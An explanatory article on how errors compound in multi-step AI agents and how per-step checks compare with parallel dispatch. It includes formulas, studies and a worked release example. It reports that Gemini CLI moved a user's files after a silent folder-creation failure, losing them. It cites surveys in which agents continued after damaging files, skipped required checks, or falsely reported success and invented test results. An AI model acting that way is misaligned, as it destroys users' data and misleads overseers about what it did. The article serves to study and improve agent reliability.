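# Sequential execution with a check after each step versus parallel dispatch in AI agents: how early errors spread and how the two are compared

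## How an agent's later actions depend on earlier ones

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing actions, seeing their results and choosing again. Its actions are tool calls, which are requests to outside software to read a file, run a command, change a database or send an email. Most useful tasks take several calls, and later ones often rely on what earlier ones did. Whoever builds or runs an agent therefore has to decide whether it should wait for each result before acting again. Sequential execution means that the agent sees the result of each action before starting the next. Parallel dispatch means that it sends out several actions before seeing the result of any of them.

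Parallel dispatch is faster and usually cheaper to run. Sequential execution allows per-step verification, in which the agent checks that an action is valid, or that it had its intended effect, before starting the next one. The choice matters most when an action goes wrong without an error message, because everything that builds on it can be wrong too.

### The Gemini CLI incident

An accident with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, shows how this happens. Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, was trying the tool out on a folder of small experiments. He called himself a "curious product manager" and no developer, according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, which relays a report by Mashable. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* gives the date as 21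 July 2025. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was in and to move the files there to "anuraag_xyz project". A copy of the Hacker News discussion of his post, on the site frontpage, preserves his wording and the main commands. They ran in this order:

1. Gemini CLI replied that it could not rename the folder it was working in. It proposed to create the new folder first and move the files afterwards.
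2. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder, for `..\anuraag_xyz project`. The two dots mean one level up from the current folder. By Gupta's account the command created nothing, and Gemini CLI carried on as if the folder existed.
3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The asterisk stands for every file in the current folder, and the files disappeared from there.
4. The asterisk does not cover subfolders, so these were still in place. Gemini CLI set about moving them separately.
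5. Gupta looked for the new folder on his desktop, could not find it and asked for his files back. After several failed searches Gemini CLI replied that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that it had lost his data.

What happened to the files is less certain than most retellings suggest. Gupta's explanation, repeated in WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), is that the Windows `move` command renames a file when the destination does not exist. Each file would then have taken the missing folder's name and overwritten the one before, until only the last was left. But Gupta wrote that analysis with AI's help and said he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line. One commenter in the frontpage copy objected that `move` stops with an error if someone points several files at a single file name. Another noticed that one file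 should remain if Gupta were right, but the transcript shows none. A third guessed that `mkdir` had failed because the destination was outside the area Gemini CLI was restricted to, but nobody in the thread settled the question.

Whatever the answer, the agent skipped what WinBuzzer calls a "read-after-write" check. Between steps 2 and 3, it could have listed the parent folder (`dir ..` on Windows) and looked for the new name. If the folder was not listed, there would have been no reason to run `move`. Gemini CLI repeatedly reported that it could see only inside the project folder, so it might have refused to list the parent folder. A refusal would still have been a warning, because an agent that cannot look at a destination should not move someone's only copies there.

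Gemini CLI tried to create the folder before moving the files, which was the right order. It could have detected the failure before the moves, but it didn't. Arguments for sequential execution therefore nearly always depend on a check after each step, and the ordering and the check are worth considering separately.

### What the model sees of the outside world

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, write the agent's loop down formally, and their notation shows where a failure can hide. At step *t* the outside world is in some state *s<sub>t</sub>*. The model picks an action *a<sub>t</sub>*, which is either a tool with its arguments or the decision to finish. Running the tool produces two things, a piece of feedback *f<sub>t</sub>* (a text, some data or an error code) and a new state of the world:

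(*f<sub>t</sub>*, *s<sub>t+1</sub>*) ← Exec(*a<sub>t</sub>*; *s<sub>t</sub>*)

After each action, the agent adds the action, its feedback and any observation of the new state to the history, and the model chooses its next action from that history. The history contains only reports of the state, so if a report is wrong or leaves out too much, the model bases its next choice on a mistaken picture of the state.

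A read, such as listing a folder, only observes the outside world, so *s<sub>t+1</sub>* equals *s<sub>t</sub>* and its only value is the feedback. A write, such as `mkdir` or `move`, changes the world. An agent that gets a read wrong can usually repeat it easily, but a wrong write may need to be cleaned up or may be impossible to undo.

The program that carries out the model's calls and returns the feedback is called the harness. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that a single session can repeat this loop hundreds of times. Some harnesses prompt the user to approve certain actions first, but this is of limited help because the user sees the text of a command and has to guess its effects.

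Failures differ in what they add to the history. A visible failure returns an error that the agent can read before trying again. For example, a command stops with an error message if the agent passes it an option that the installed version does not support. A silent failure appears to succeed but has the wrong effect or none. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) gives the example of an edit that replaces lines 40 to 52 of a file. If someone has added a line near the top since the agent last read the file, the edit overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. Althoubi attributes the difference to how the agent expresses the action. An edit that quotes the text to be replaced fails visibly when that text is not where the agent expects it, because the edit finds no match.

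Agents often continue working after doing damage. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Some of these reports describe actual harm or a demonstrated attack, and the agent's reaction is known. In 68% of those, the agent continued as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. One agent erased a file and then immediately wrote that no problems had occurred. These figures don't measure how often agents fail, since people report disasters and seldom report uneventful sessions. They do suggest that an agent can't be relied on to report a file operation that has gone badly wrong.

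Agents also do not reliably check their own work. *Soteria* (2026), which presents a system for holding agents to written rules, reports how Google's Gemini 3 Flash performed without that system on 43 office and data tasks. One of the rules was to read a file back after every write. The agent broke at least one rule in 21 of the 43 tasks, most often by writing without checking. In one run, it made only two calls. It fetched a list of experiments, then wrote a results file without looking at the folder beforehand or at the file afterward. Some of the unchecked files may have been correct, so the 21 violations mainly show how often the agent skipped checks and are weak evidence of how often it made errors.

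### A release in ten actions

The incident involved only a few commands. The dependencies are easier to follow in a slightly longer task. Suppose a software company asks an agent to publish a new version of its product, which takes ten actions.

| Action | Kind | What it does | Relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | read | looks up the new version number | – |
| A2 | read | looks up where the three finished files are | – |
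| A3 | read | looks up the release notes | – |
| A4 | read | looks up which customers to notify | – |
| A5 | write | creates a release record, and a folder for it, from these four results | A1 to A4 |
| A6 | write | copies the first file into the folder | A5 |
| A7 | write | copies the second file into the folder | A5 |
| A8 | write | copies the third file into the folder | A5 |
| A9 | write | switches the public download link to the folder | A6 to A8 |
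| A10 | write | emails the customers that the new version is out | A9 |

Now let A5 fail silently. The release system saves the record and returns "created", but the folder is not there.

What A6 does depends on the copying tool. Some tools stop when the destination folder is missing, so the silent failure becomes visible one action later. Others create a new file with the missing folder's name. A commenter in the frontpage thread tried this with the Linux command for moving a file. He gave it one file and a folder that did not exist, and the command returned a success code. If the release tool works the same way, A6 creates a file with the folder's name, A7 overwrites it with the second file, and A8 overwrites that with the third, and all three copies return success.

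A9 then points the public link at a single file with a misleading name instead of a folder of three files. A10 tells every customer to download it. The agent made one mistake, or perhaps none if the fault was in the release system. But A6 to A10 all had the wrong effect, even though each was a sensible action for an agent whose history contained the word "created".

The damage also gets harder to repair as the agent continues. If the agent lists the folder straight after A5, it finds nothing there and has one action to redo. After A8 it has to delete the stray file and repeat the copies, which is easy because the originals are untouched. After A9 some visitors have already followed a broken link. After A10 the emails are in the customers' inboxes, and the company can only send another to apologise.

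When actions rely on one another, dispatching them in parallel can make a visible failure as harmful as a silent one. Suppose the agent sends A5 to A10 all at once, and A5 fails with a clear error message. By the time the agent sees the error, the emails may have gone out.

### The argument for one step at a time

According to Althoubi, one early action that fails silently "can quietly invalidate everything after it". The agent chooses later actions on the assumption that earlier ones worked. A silent failure leaves no error in the history, so nothing prompts the model to stop or triggers methods that repair errors once they appear. The agent keeps making changes, some of them permanent. In the reports gathered by Zhong and colleagues, 40% of the cases with a known outcome ended in data or secrets that nobody could fully recover. Longer tasks have more steps where this can happen, so they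 are less likely to finish correctly. Checking each action before the next confines an error to the action that caused it.

People who accept this argument disagree about where to put the check. Althoubi wants a lightweight, fixed test before each action that rejects any command or edit it cannot confirm. On this view, a needless rejection does little harm because the agent can try again, whereas it cannot recover from a corruption it never notices. Zhong and colleagues put more emphasis on checking after the action, with a filesystem that shows the agent what each command changed and lets it undo the change. Either kind of check can fail. Both require the agent to wait, so an argument for checking becomes an argument for sequential execution. In the release task, the agent would confirm that the folder exists before A6, that it holds three files before A9, and that the public link works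 before A10.

### The argument for sending actions together

Parallel dispatch saves time when actions do not need each other's results, as is true within the group of four lookups (A1 to A4) and within the group of three copies (A6 to A8). An agent that takes all ten actions one at a time needs ten model turns, and in each turn it reads the history and chooses the next action. If it sends the four lookups together and the three copies together, it needs five turns. If it takes the actions one at a time and adds a read after each of the six writes, it needs sixteen. If a turn takes four seconds and any tool call takes one second, the same release takes 50 seconds one action at a time, 25 seconds with parallel dispatch and 80 seconds with the added reads.

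Cost follows a similar pattern, because the model rereads the history at every turn. If each earlier result counts as one unit, the agent that makes one call at a time reads 45 units (0 + 1 + 2 + ... + 9). The one that groups its calls reads 26, and the one that checks every write reads 120. Providers often charge less for text that a model has already read, so the bills differ less than these numbers imply, but their order is the same. Xu and colleagues include such costs in the agent's objective, which is the expected reward for the task minus λ times the cost, where cost can cover the number of calls, delay, fees and risk. The weight λ reflects how much the user minds the cost. It may be high for someone waiting at a screen and close to zero for a job that runs overnight.

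Xu and colleagues also dispute that going step by step is safer. They argue that agents working through one long chain cannot run independent operations in parallel and let early wrong decisions accumulate. The remedy they describe is to plan which actions depend on which, then run the independent ones together. They warn that when several writes run at once, the result can depend on which finishes first (a race condition), and they count managing this problem among the main obstacles to stable systems on long tasks.

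## Estimating how errors accumulate over a sequence of actions

The value of a check depends on how quickly errors accumulate without one, and a short formula gives a first estimate. Let *p* be the per-step reliability, the probability that one action is right given that everything before it was right. Let *n* be the horizon, the number of dependent actions the task needs. The first action is right with probability *p*. If it was right, the second is right with probability *p* too, so both are right with probability *p* × *p*. Continuing to the last action gives:

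success = *p<sup>n</sup>*

An agent that gets each action right 99% of the time has a 0.99<sup>50</sup> = 0.605 chance of completing 50 actions without error, so about two runs in five contain at least one mistake.

| Per-step reliability | Success over 10 actions | Over 50 | Over 200 | Actions until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.599 | 0.077 | under 0.001 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.605 | 0.134 | 69 |
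| 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.819 | 693 |

The last column comes from solving the formula for the number of steps, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) do in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Success falls to a chosen level *s* after ln(*s*) / ln(*p*) steps. They draw the optimistic conclusion that raising *p* from 0.99 to 0.999, which looks like a tiny gain on a test of single steps, lets an agent work for about ten times as many steps.

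Sinha and colleagues state that the formula assumes actions are independent and equally reliable, and that the agent never corrects itself, so a single error fails the task. Because *p* is already conditional on there being no earlier errors, multiplying the values for the individual actions (*p<sub>1</sub>* × *p<sub>2</sub>* × ... × *p<sub>n</sub>*) is exact even when the actions are not independent. The estimate is wrong if the user enters a single value for a *p* that changes between actions, or if the agent repairs some of its errors.

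### What a check adds

Suppose the agent checks each action before starting the next. Let *d* be the chance that the check catches a wrong action, and *r* the chance that the repair then works. An action now ends up right if it was right at the first attempt, or if it was wrong but the agent caught and repaired it:

*p′* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*dr*

With *d* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.95, a per-action reliability of 0.99 rises to 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.855 = 0.99855. Over 50 actions, the chance of success rises from 0.605 to 0.930. The check removes 85.5% of the errors, so the agent can take about seven times as many actions before its chance of success falls to half (478 instead of 69).

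The detection rate *d* and the repair rate *r* matter equally. An agent that detects every error but can repair only half of them does no better than one that detects half and repairs all of those. The detection rate depends on what the check examines, and the repair rate depends mostly on whether the action can be undone.

The formula leaves out false alarms, which can lower the success rate considerably because most actions are right. If the check wrongly flags one right action in 50, and the agent spoils one in ten of those while trying to fix them, the error rate per action rises by 0.99 × 0.02 × 0.1, or about 0.002, and the probability of success over 50 actions drops from 0.930 to 0.842. If the agent spoiled half of the wrongly flagged actions, it would do slightly worse with the check than without it.

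In the release task, ten unchecked actions at 0.99 succeed with probability 0.904. Checking the six writes raises this to 0.99<sup>4</sup> × 0.99855<sup>6</sup> = 0.952. Checking the four lookups as well would give 0.986, because a wrong read can also make the task fail. For example, if A4 returns last year's customer list, A10 can work perfectly and still email the wrong people. The 0.952 is slightly too high because it assumes that the agent can repair 95% of the errors it catches in every write. A sent email can't be recalled, so if *r* is zero for A10, the result is 0.944, and a check on that action is useful only before it runs.

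### Why order makes no difference to the formula

The formula *p<sup>n</sup>* alone is not a reason to prefer sequential execution, because it gives the same chance of success for parallel dispatch. If the agent dispatches the three copies A6 to A8 in parallel, all three must still work, and the chance of that is 0.99<sup>3</sup> = 0.970, the same as if it made them one by one. The chance that the unchecked release succeeds is 0.904 either way.

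Sequential execution gives the agent a chance to see an error and correct it before building on it. If A5 to A10 all go out at once, a check can still find the missing folder afterwards, but there is far more to repair by then, so *d* is unchanged in the formula and *r* is lower. Dispatching dependent actions together can also lower *p*, because the agent has to guess results it has not seen. For instance, if the release system chooses the folder's name, an agent that sends A6 along with A5 has to guess where to put the file.

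Neither problem arises within a group of actions that don't depend on one another. The agent can dispatch the four lookups together, create and check the folder, dispatch the three copies together, check all three together, and then take and check A9 and A10 one at a time. It makes the same six checks and gets the same 0.952, if each check works as well in a group as alone. With the same timings as before, this takes nine model turns and 45 seconds instead of sixteen turns and 80 seconds. Reliability improves because the agent checks before each dependent stage, and making the three copies one after another doesn't improve it further.

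### When one mistake leads to more

*p<sup>n</sup>* is the chance of a run with no mistakes, but it does not measure how bad the other runs are. Researchers in imitation learning studied that question long before language-model agents existed. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded choices, so it practises only in situations the expert encountered. One mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, where it is more likely to make another.

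In 2010 Ross and Bagnell showed that the number of mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps, because a longer task has more places for a first mistake and more steps after it to spoil. If each action has a 0.99 chance of being right until the first mistake, and every action after that is wrong, a run of 50 actions contains 10.9 wrong ones on average, and a run of 100 contains 37. If the program returns to the right path after each mistake, the averages are 0.5 and 1. The chance of completing 50 actions without a mistake is 0.605 in both cases.

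*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) presents a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts for itself, an expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reaches, and the learner trains again on the enlarged set of examples. Over several rounds, it learns what to do after its own mistakes. With this training, the expected number of mistakes grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps rather than its square. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

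A check after each action can produce a similar change without retraining, because it returns the agent to a state where its next action makes sense. It can't do this if the action is irreversible.

### Does reliability stay the same during a run?

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested the formula on nine models over 10,664 runs. A simulator provided the correct answer for every task. In three of the four kinds of task, the agent received a series of instructions to update the balances of several accounts, follow one variable through a list of assignments, or apply edits to a short text. In the fourth, it had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link to reveal the next. Tasks had between 2 and 32 steps.

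For each of the 36 combinations of model and task, Mittal compared a geometric curve like *p<sup>n</sup>* with a straight line and with a threshold, where success stays steady for a while and then drops. The geometric curve fitted best in 28. The models include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which are far behind current ones, so the success rates are of little use now, but the shape of the curves is more likely to apply to newer models.

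The exceptions matter when extrapolating from short tests. On the hidden chain, the model Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in every run at 2 and 4 steps, in 87% of runs at 8, and in 13% at 16. With a constant *p*, 87% at 8 steps would mean 76% at 16. All the success rates on this task are multiples of one fifteenth, so each is probably a rough estimate from about 15 runs, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to chance.

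Mittal also found that average per-step accuracy in long runs fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third, and interprets this as a rising risk of error. Errors carried forward from earlier steps could also explain the drop. After one wrong balance, every later balance is wrong too, even if the agent does each new sum correctly. An average over all steps counts these inherited errors along with new ones, so it can fall even if *p*, the chance that an agent with no errors so far gets the next step right, stays the same.

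### Fresh errors and inherited ones

Sinha and colleagues separated new errors from inherited ones by scoring each step on whether it correctly updated the previous value, even if that value was wrong. They gave each model a list of common words, each paired with a number. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models performed the first step almost perfectly, but even for the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. A 50% chance at 15 turns corresponds to a constant accuracy of about 0.955 per step, which is well below the accuracy on the first step.

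To find out why accuracy fell over successive turns, the researchers rewrote the model's record of its own past answers. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so a long history lowers accuracy even when it contains no errors. Very large models (over 200 billion parameters) showed almost none of this decline. Adding wrong answers to the record lowered accuracy at turn 100 further, and more wrong answers lowered it more. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and it affected larger models too.

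The harm from a long history lowers *p* even when every earlier step was correct, so *p<sup>n</sup>* overestimates the chance of a perfect run if *p* was measured on early steps. Self-conditioning starts only after an error, so it doesn't change that chance. But it makes further errors more likely and a late repair less likely, which is a reason to catch errors early.

Thinking models are trained to reason at length before answering. With thinking turned on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier answers in their history were wrong as when they were all correct. Most current agents run on thinking models, so self-conditioning may be a smaller problem than the main experiment implies. However, this result comes from one family of models doing sums, and their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. An agent that fails to create a folder also has an error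 outside its history, because the folder is still missing however well the agent reasons afterward.

Self-conditioning also seems to occur in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that a pattern like it appeared in about 20% of those on GAIA (general assistance), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). They note that deciding which steps were correct in such tasks is a matter of judgement.

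Telling the model to recheck its previous total at each turn did not solve the problem. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. A model that rechecks its own work by the same method can have a low *d* in the formula and can also turn right answers into wrong ones.

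### One hash in 196 calls

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, followed errors through a much longer chain. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard function that turns text into a fixed-length code, one small operation at a time. This takes 196 dependent tool calls. Between calls, the model has to carry four large numbers forward in its context, and one wrong digit makes the result wrong.

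Pai and Xian compared every call with the correct sequence. They inserted only the first difference into an otherwise correct computation and examined the resulting code. This separated the original error from its consequences, and they concluded that each failed run they traced had a single originating error. The tools never miscalculated. Most commonly, the model passed the four numbers on in the wrong order, and the tool computed a correct answer from the wrong inputs. A check that only tests whether each call returned successfully would have caught none of these errors. To catch them, a check has to compare the inputs with what the previous step produced.

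Of the 34 runs that produced a code, 21 (62%) were right, which implies a per-step reliability of 0.9975 under *p<sup>n</sup>*. Another 71 runs on the same provider never produced a code, because they looped, stopped early, or were development runs that someone interrupted. If all 105 runs are counted, the success rate is 20% and the implied per-step reliability is 0.992. The real value for a finished set-up lies between these two estimates. The difference between them is large over a long task. Over 196 actions, 0.9975 gives a success rate of 61% and 0.992 gives 21%.

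The errors were also unevenly spread. Seven long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the 64, and none of the successful runs did. A single *p* can't describe an agent that is reliable almost everywhere but weak at one point. A check at that point would help more than the same check anywhere else.

Whether the harness passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it on each turn mattered even more. The model could complete the whole chain with that reasoning, but runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls when the harness removed it. Per-step reliability therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and a figure from one set-up may be badly wrong for another.

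### Whether to shorten the history

These studies seem to disagree about how much of its history an agent should keep. Mittal found that the odds of success fell faster with a shortened history. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds by about 0.50, compared with about 0.64 when the agent kept its full history. Sinha and colleagues found the opposite for models without thinking, which worked correctly for longer when they kept only the most recent turns.

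The most likely explanation is that they removed different things. To keep a running total, the model needs only the last total and the next number, so dropping old turns removes old mistakes without removing anything it needs. Mittal thinks that shortening the history in his tests removed earlier reasoning that the agent still relied on, and the collapse in the MD5 runs is consistent with this. The release agent could safely drop the text of a failed search, but not the path of the folder it created in A5.

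Mittal also compared giving the agent all the instructions in a single turn with giving it one instruction per turn. Success fell at about the same rate in both cases as the task got longer, but the single-turn agent started from a lower success rate and did worse at every length. This is some evidence that splitting dependent work into turns helps even without an outside check. It is not a test of parallel dispatch, because the model still had to work through dependent steps in order.

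### Mixing easy and hard tasks

Averaging *p* over different kinds of task makes long runs look less reliable than they are overall, and hides the fact that nearly all the failures fall on one kind. Suppose an agent has a per-step reliability of 1 on half of its tasks and 0.98 on the other half. The average is 0.99, so the formula predicts success rates of 0.605 over 50 actions and 0.134 over 200. The true rates are 0.682 and 0.509, because the easy half never fails.

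Something similar probably explains Mittal's projections for longer tasks. He reports a mean per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects success rates of 0.42 at 8 steps and 0.24 at 100. But if every step had a reliability of 0.61, the success rate at 8 steps would be only 0.61<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.02. The projected rates make sense if some combinations of model and task almost never fail and so raise the average, which makes these rates a poor estimate of a typical agent's chance of success.

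Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, conclude that independent errors at a constant rate are a useful null model, or baseline for comparison, but not a confirmed law. They see real agents depart from this model in both the timing and severity of failures. Some coding agents show warning signs before they fail, which should not happen if errors were independent and equally likely at every step. In Vending-Bench, where an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went wrong and rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly linked to the agent's context filling up.

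The case for checks that can stop a run is stronger when runs go either well or very badly. An 80% success rate is tolerable if the other 20% of runs produce slightly wrong reports, but much less so if they wipe folders.

### Agents that repair their own errors

The main objection to *p<sup>n</sup>* is that capable agents notice and fix many of their mistakes. For example, a coding agent writes a faulty function, runs the tests, reads the error and tries again. If any single mistake made the whole task fail, an agent would need a per-step reliability of 0.9993 to have even a 50% chance of completing a task of 1,000 actions.

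The best-known measurements of long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it would complete with 50% probability, measured by the time a human expert would need. A time horizon can't serve as *n* in the formula because it doesn't measure the agent's own time or the number of actions it takes. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

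METR's latest results, dated 20 November 2026, appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Agents could hardly complete week-long tasks if they never recovered from a mistake.

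Even if an agent repairs a steady share of its errors, its chance of success still declines geometrically, but more slowly. It becomes (*p′*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p′* is the chance that a step succeeds or is repaired. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord showed that a model of this kind fitted METR's earlier data. He assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for good in each minute that the task would take a human. Every agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and at twice that length it succeeds a quarter of the time.

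Under Ord's model, high reliability looks much further off than the headline figures suggest. An agent completes 80% of tasks that are about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% of tasks that are about a seventieth as long. If GPT-6 Astra's half-life is 40 hours, it would complete 80% of tasks that take about 13 hours, but 99% only of tasks that take about 35 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and much shorter ones.

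Later evidence counts against a constant risk per minute. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily after that. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's results for the older model GPT-5 also show that success depends heavily on the particular task. Among tasks close to its horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Trying again helps with the inconsistent third. On tasks that an agent never solves, a check can stop it from doing damage, but its attempt to fix the error is unlikely to work.

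The horizons are uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November set are also estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the effect of errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

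Everyday work may be much harder for AI than the benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those that AI could handle at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. By Faisal's account of the same analysis, the 80% horizons inside the two companies were about 16 and 9 minutes. The gap is very wide, but the exact ratios are uncertain because Naam's estimates depend on converting another index of AI ability into time horizons.

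Part of the reason may be that some failures are visible and others are silent. Programs that fail to run and tests that fail give an agent many error messages, which raises *d* without anyone adding a check. A misfiled record or an email to the wrong person returns no error. Reports collected by Zhong and colleagues suggest that agents often carry on after damaging files. An agent that is good at repairing its mistakes in a well-tested codebase can therefore be poor at it in a customer database, so a long time horizon on software tasks is weak evidence that the agent can do without checks elsewhere.

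### Estimating the numbers for a particular agent

Anyone using the formulas has to measure *p* on their own tasks, with the model and harness they intend to run. The count should include actions only up to the first error in each run, since later actions may be wrong only because of that error. *p* should be measured separately for reads, for writes and for each tool.

Short trials can make an agent look more reliable than it is. A hundred actions without an error are still compatible with an error rate of about 3% at the 95% confidence level, and at that rate the chance of completing 50 actions without an error is 0.97<sup>50</sup>, or 0.22. It takes roughly 300 error-free actions to be equally confident that *p* is at least 0.99. Some trials should also be as long as the real task, because several of Mittal's models looked perfect at four steps but had almost entirely failed by sixteen.

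The tester can estimate *d* by planting known errors, such as a "created" message for a folder that doesn't exist, and counting how many the check catches. To estimate *r*, the tester counts how many of the caught errors the agent then fixes without breaking anything else. The same trial should include actions that worked, to measure how often the check raises a false alarm. If *dr* is close to zero, waiting for a result before each action takes time and adds almost no reliability, except where the agent needs that result to choose its next action.

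## Working out which actions can run at the same time

Waiting for a result is useful only if a later action depends on it, so an agent that dispatches actions in parallel needs a way to determine which actions depend on others. In an ordinary agent loop, only the model tracks these dependencies. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to change some code and then run the tests. Nothing in the software stops the model from running the tests first. Of 70 open-source agent projects in that analysis, 42 use this kind of loop.

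The alternative is to write the dependencies down. Someone labels what each action does, draws an arrow wherever one action has to wait for another, and groups actions that don't have to wait for each other into levels that can run together. Compilers use much the same method to decide which instructions they can safely reorder.

### Labelling the actions

*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) gives every tool one of four effect labels: pure action, read, reversible write or irreversible write. A pure action, such as turning "next Friday" into a date, computes its result from its inputs alone. A reversible write, such as moving a calendar event, makes a change that the agent can correct later. An irreversible write deletes data, reaches other people or moves money. The label depends on the action's consequences, not its mechanism. Sending an email only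 adds a message to a mailbox, but it is irreversible because the recipients may already have read it by the time the agent tries to correct it.

Each tool also needs a label for whether it is idempotent, which can't be inferred from whether its effect is reversible. Cancelling an order is idempotent even though it can't be undone, because a second cancellation changes nothing. Creating a calendar event can be undone, but it isn't idempotent because a second call creates a second event.

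The last label, the footprint, lists what the action reads and writes. It can depend on the action's arguments. In Kovalenko and Redchych's system, a tool that updates an event reads and writes only that event, while a search reads all events. If an argument is not yet known, the footprint covers every value the argument could take.

The release task from earlier gets these labels:

| Actions | Effect | Idempotent | Reads | Writes |
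|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to A4 (lookups) | read | yes | version number, file locations, release notes, customer list | – |
| A5 (record and folder) | reversible write | no | results of A1 to A4 | release record, folder |
| A6 to A8 (copies) | reversible write | yes | folder, one finished file each | one file each in the folder |
| A9 (public link) | irreversible | yes | folder and its three files | public link |
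| A10 (emails) | irreversible | no | customer list, public link | customers' inboxes |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. The company can switch the public link back after A9, but it can't recall what visitors have already downloaded, so A9 counts as irreversible. A10 is harder to label because the email software never opens the public link, so a footprint copied from its code would leave the link out. But the email tells customers that the new version is available, which is true only if the link works. The person writing the labels has to know this and add the link to the footprint.

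### Three kinds of conflict

Shanghooshabad (2026), in *FAOPs*, a proposal for checking agent workflows before they run, gives an exact test. Two actions *a* and *b* are independent if

Write(*a*) ∩ (Read(*b*) ∪ Write(*b*)) = ∅ and Write(*b*) ∩ Read(*a*) = ∅

In words, neither action changes anything that the other reads or changes. If *a* comes before *b* in the plan, a pair can fail the test in three ways:

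- Read after write: *b* reads something that *a* changes. A6 copies a file into the folder that A5 creates. If A6 runs first, there is no folder.
- Write after read: *b* changes something that *a* reads. Suppose the agent notes down the old public link before A9, in case it has to switch back. If A9 runs first, the agent notes down the new link and the old one is lost.
- Write after write: both actions change the same thing. Suppose the agent points the public link at a maintenance page while it copies the files, and A9 later points it at the folder. If the two calls run in the wrong order, visitors are left on the maintenance page.

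A read that runs too early may at least return an error. In the other two examples every call succeeds, so the failure is silent. The last example also shows that idempotent actions can conflict, because swapping the order of the two changes to the link causes harm even though either change can be repeated safely.

Shanghooshabad adds cautious rules for cases where the labels are incomplete. If nobody knows whether an action reads or writes a resource, the action counts as a write. Two names that may lead to the same data count as one, so a banking system and a ledger service conflict if both can reach the same accounts. Even two reads are independent only if both use the same version of the data, because something outside the workflow, such as another agent, could change the data between them.

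How finely the footprints divide up the data also matters. Labelling each of the three copies A6 to A8 "writes the folder" is safe, but slower because the copies then conflict and have to run one after another. They can run together if each is labelled "writes this file in the folder".

A footprint describes what an action does when it works as intended. The labels make the three copies independent, but the copies can still overwrite one another if A5 has failed silently, so the agent needs to check A5 before starting them.

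Footprints also leave out decisions. Suppose the agent searches the bug tracker for serious faults before it publishes anything. A5 uses nothing from that search, so the two actions pass the test. But the agent should not create a release if the search finds a serious fault, so the two need an arrow between them too.

### Grouping actions into levels

A program can build the dependency graph by checking every pair of actions in the planned order and drawing an arrow from the earlier action to the later one wherever they conflict. Ten actions make 45 pairs, which it can test instantly. An action with no arrows leading into it goes in level 1. Any other action goes one level after the last level containing an action it has to wait for, so if that level is 3, the action goes in level 4.

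The four lookups form level 1 of the release task, A5 is level 2, the three copies are level 3, A9 is level 4 and A10 is level 5. Some arrows don't affect the levels. For example, A10 needs the customer list from A4, but it already has to wait for A9.

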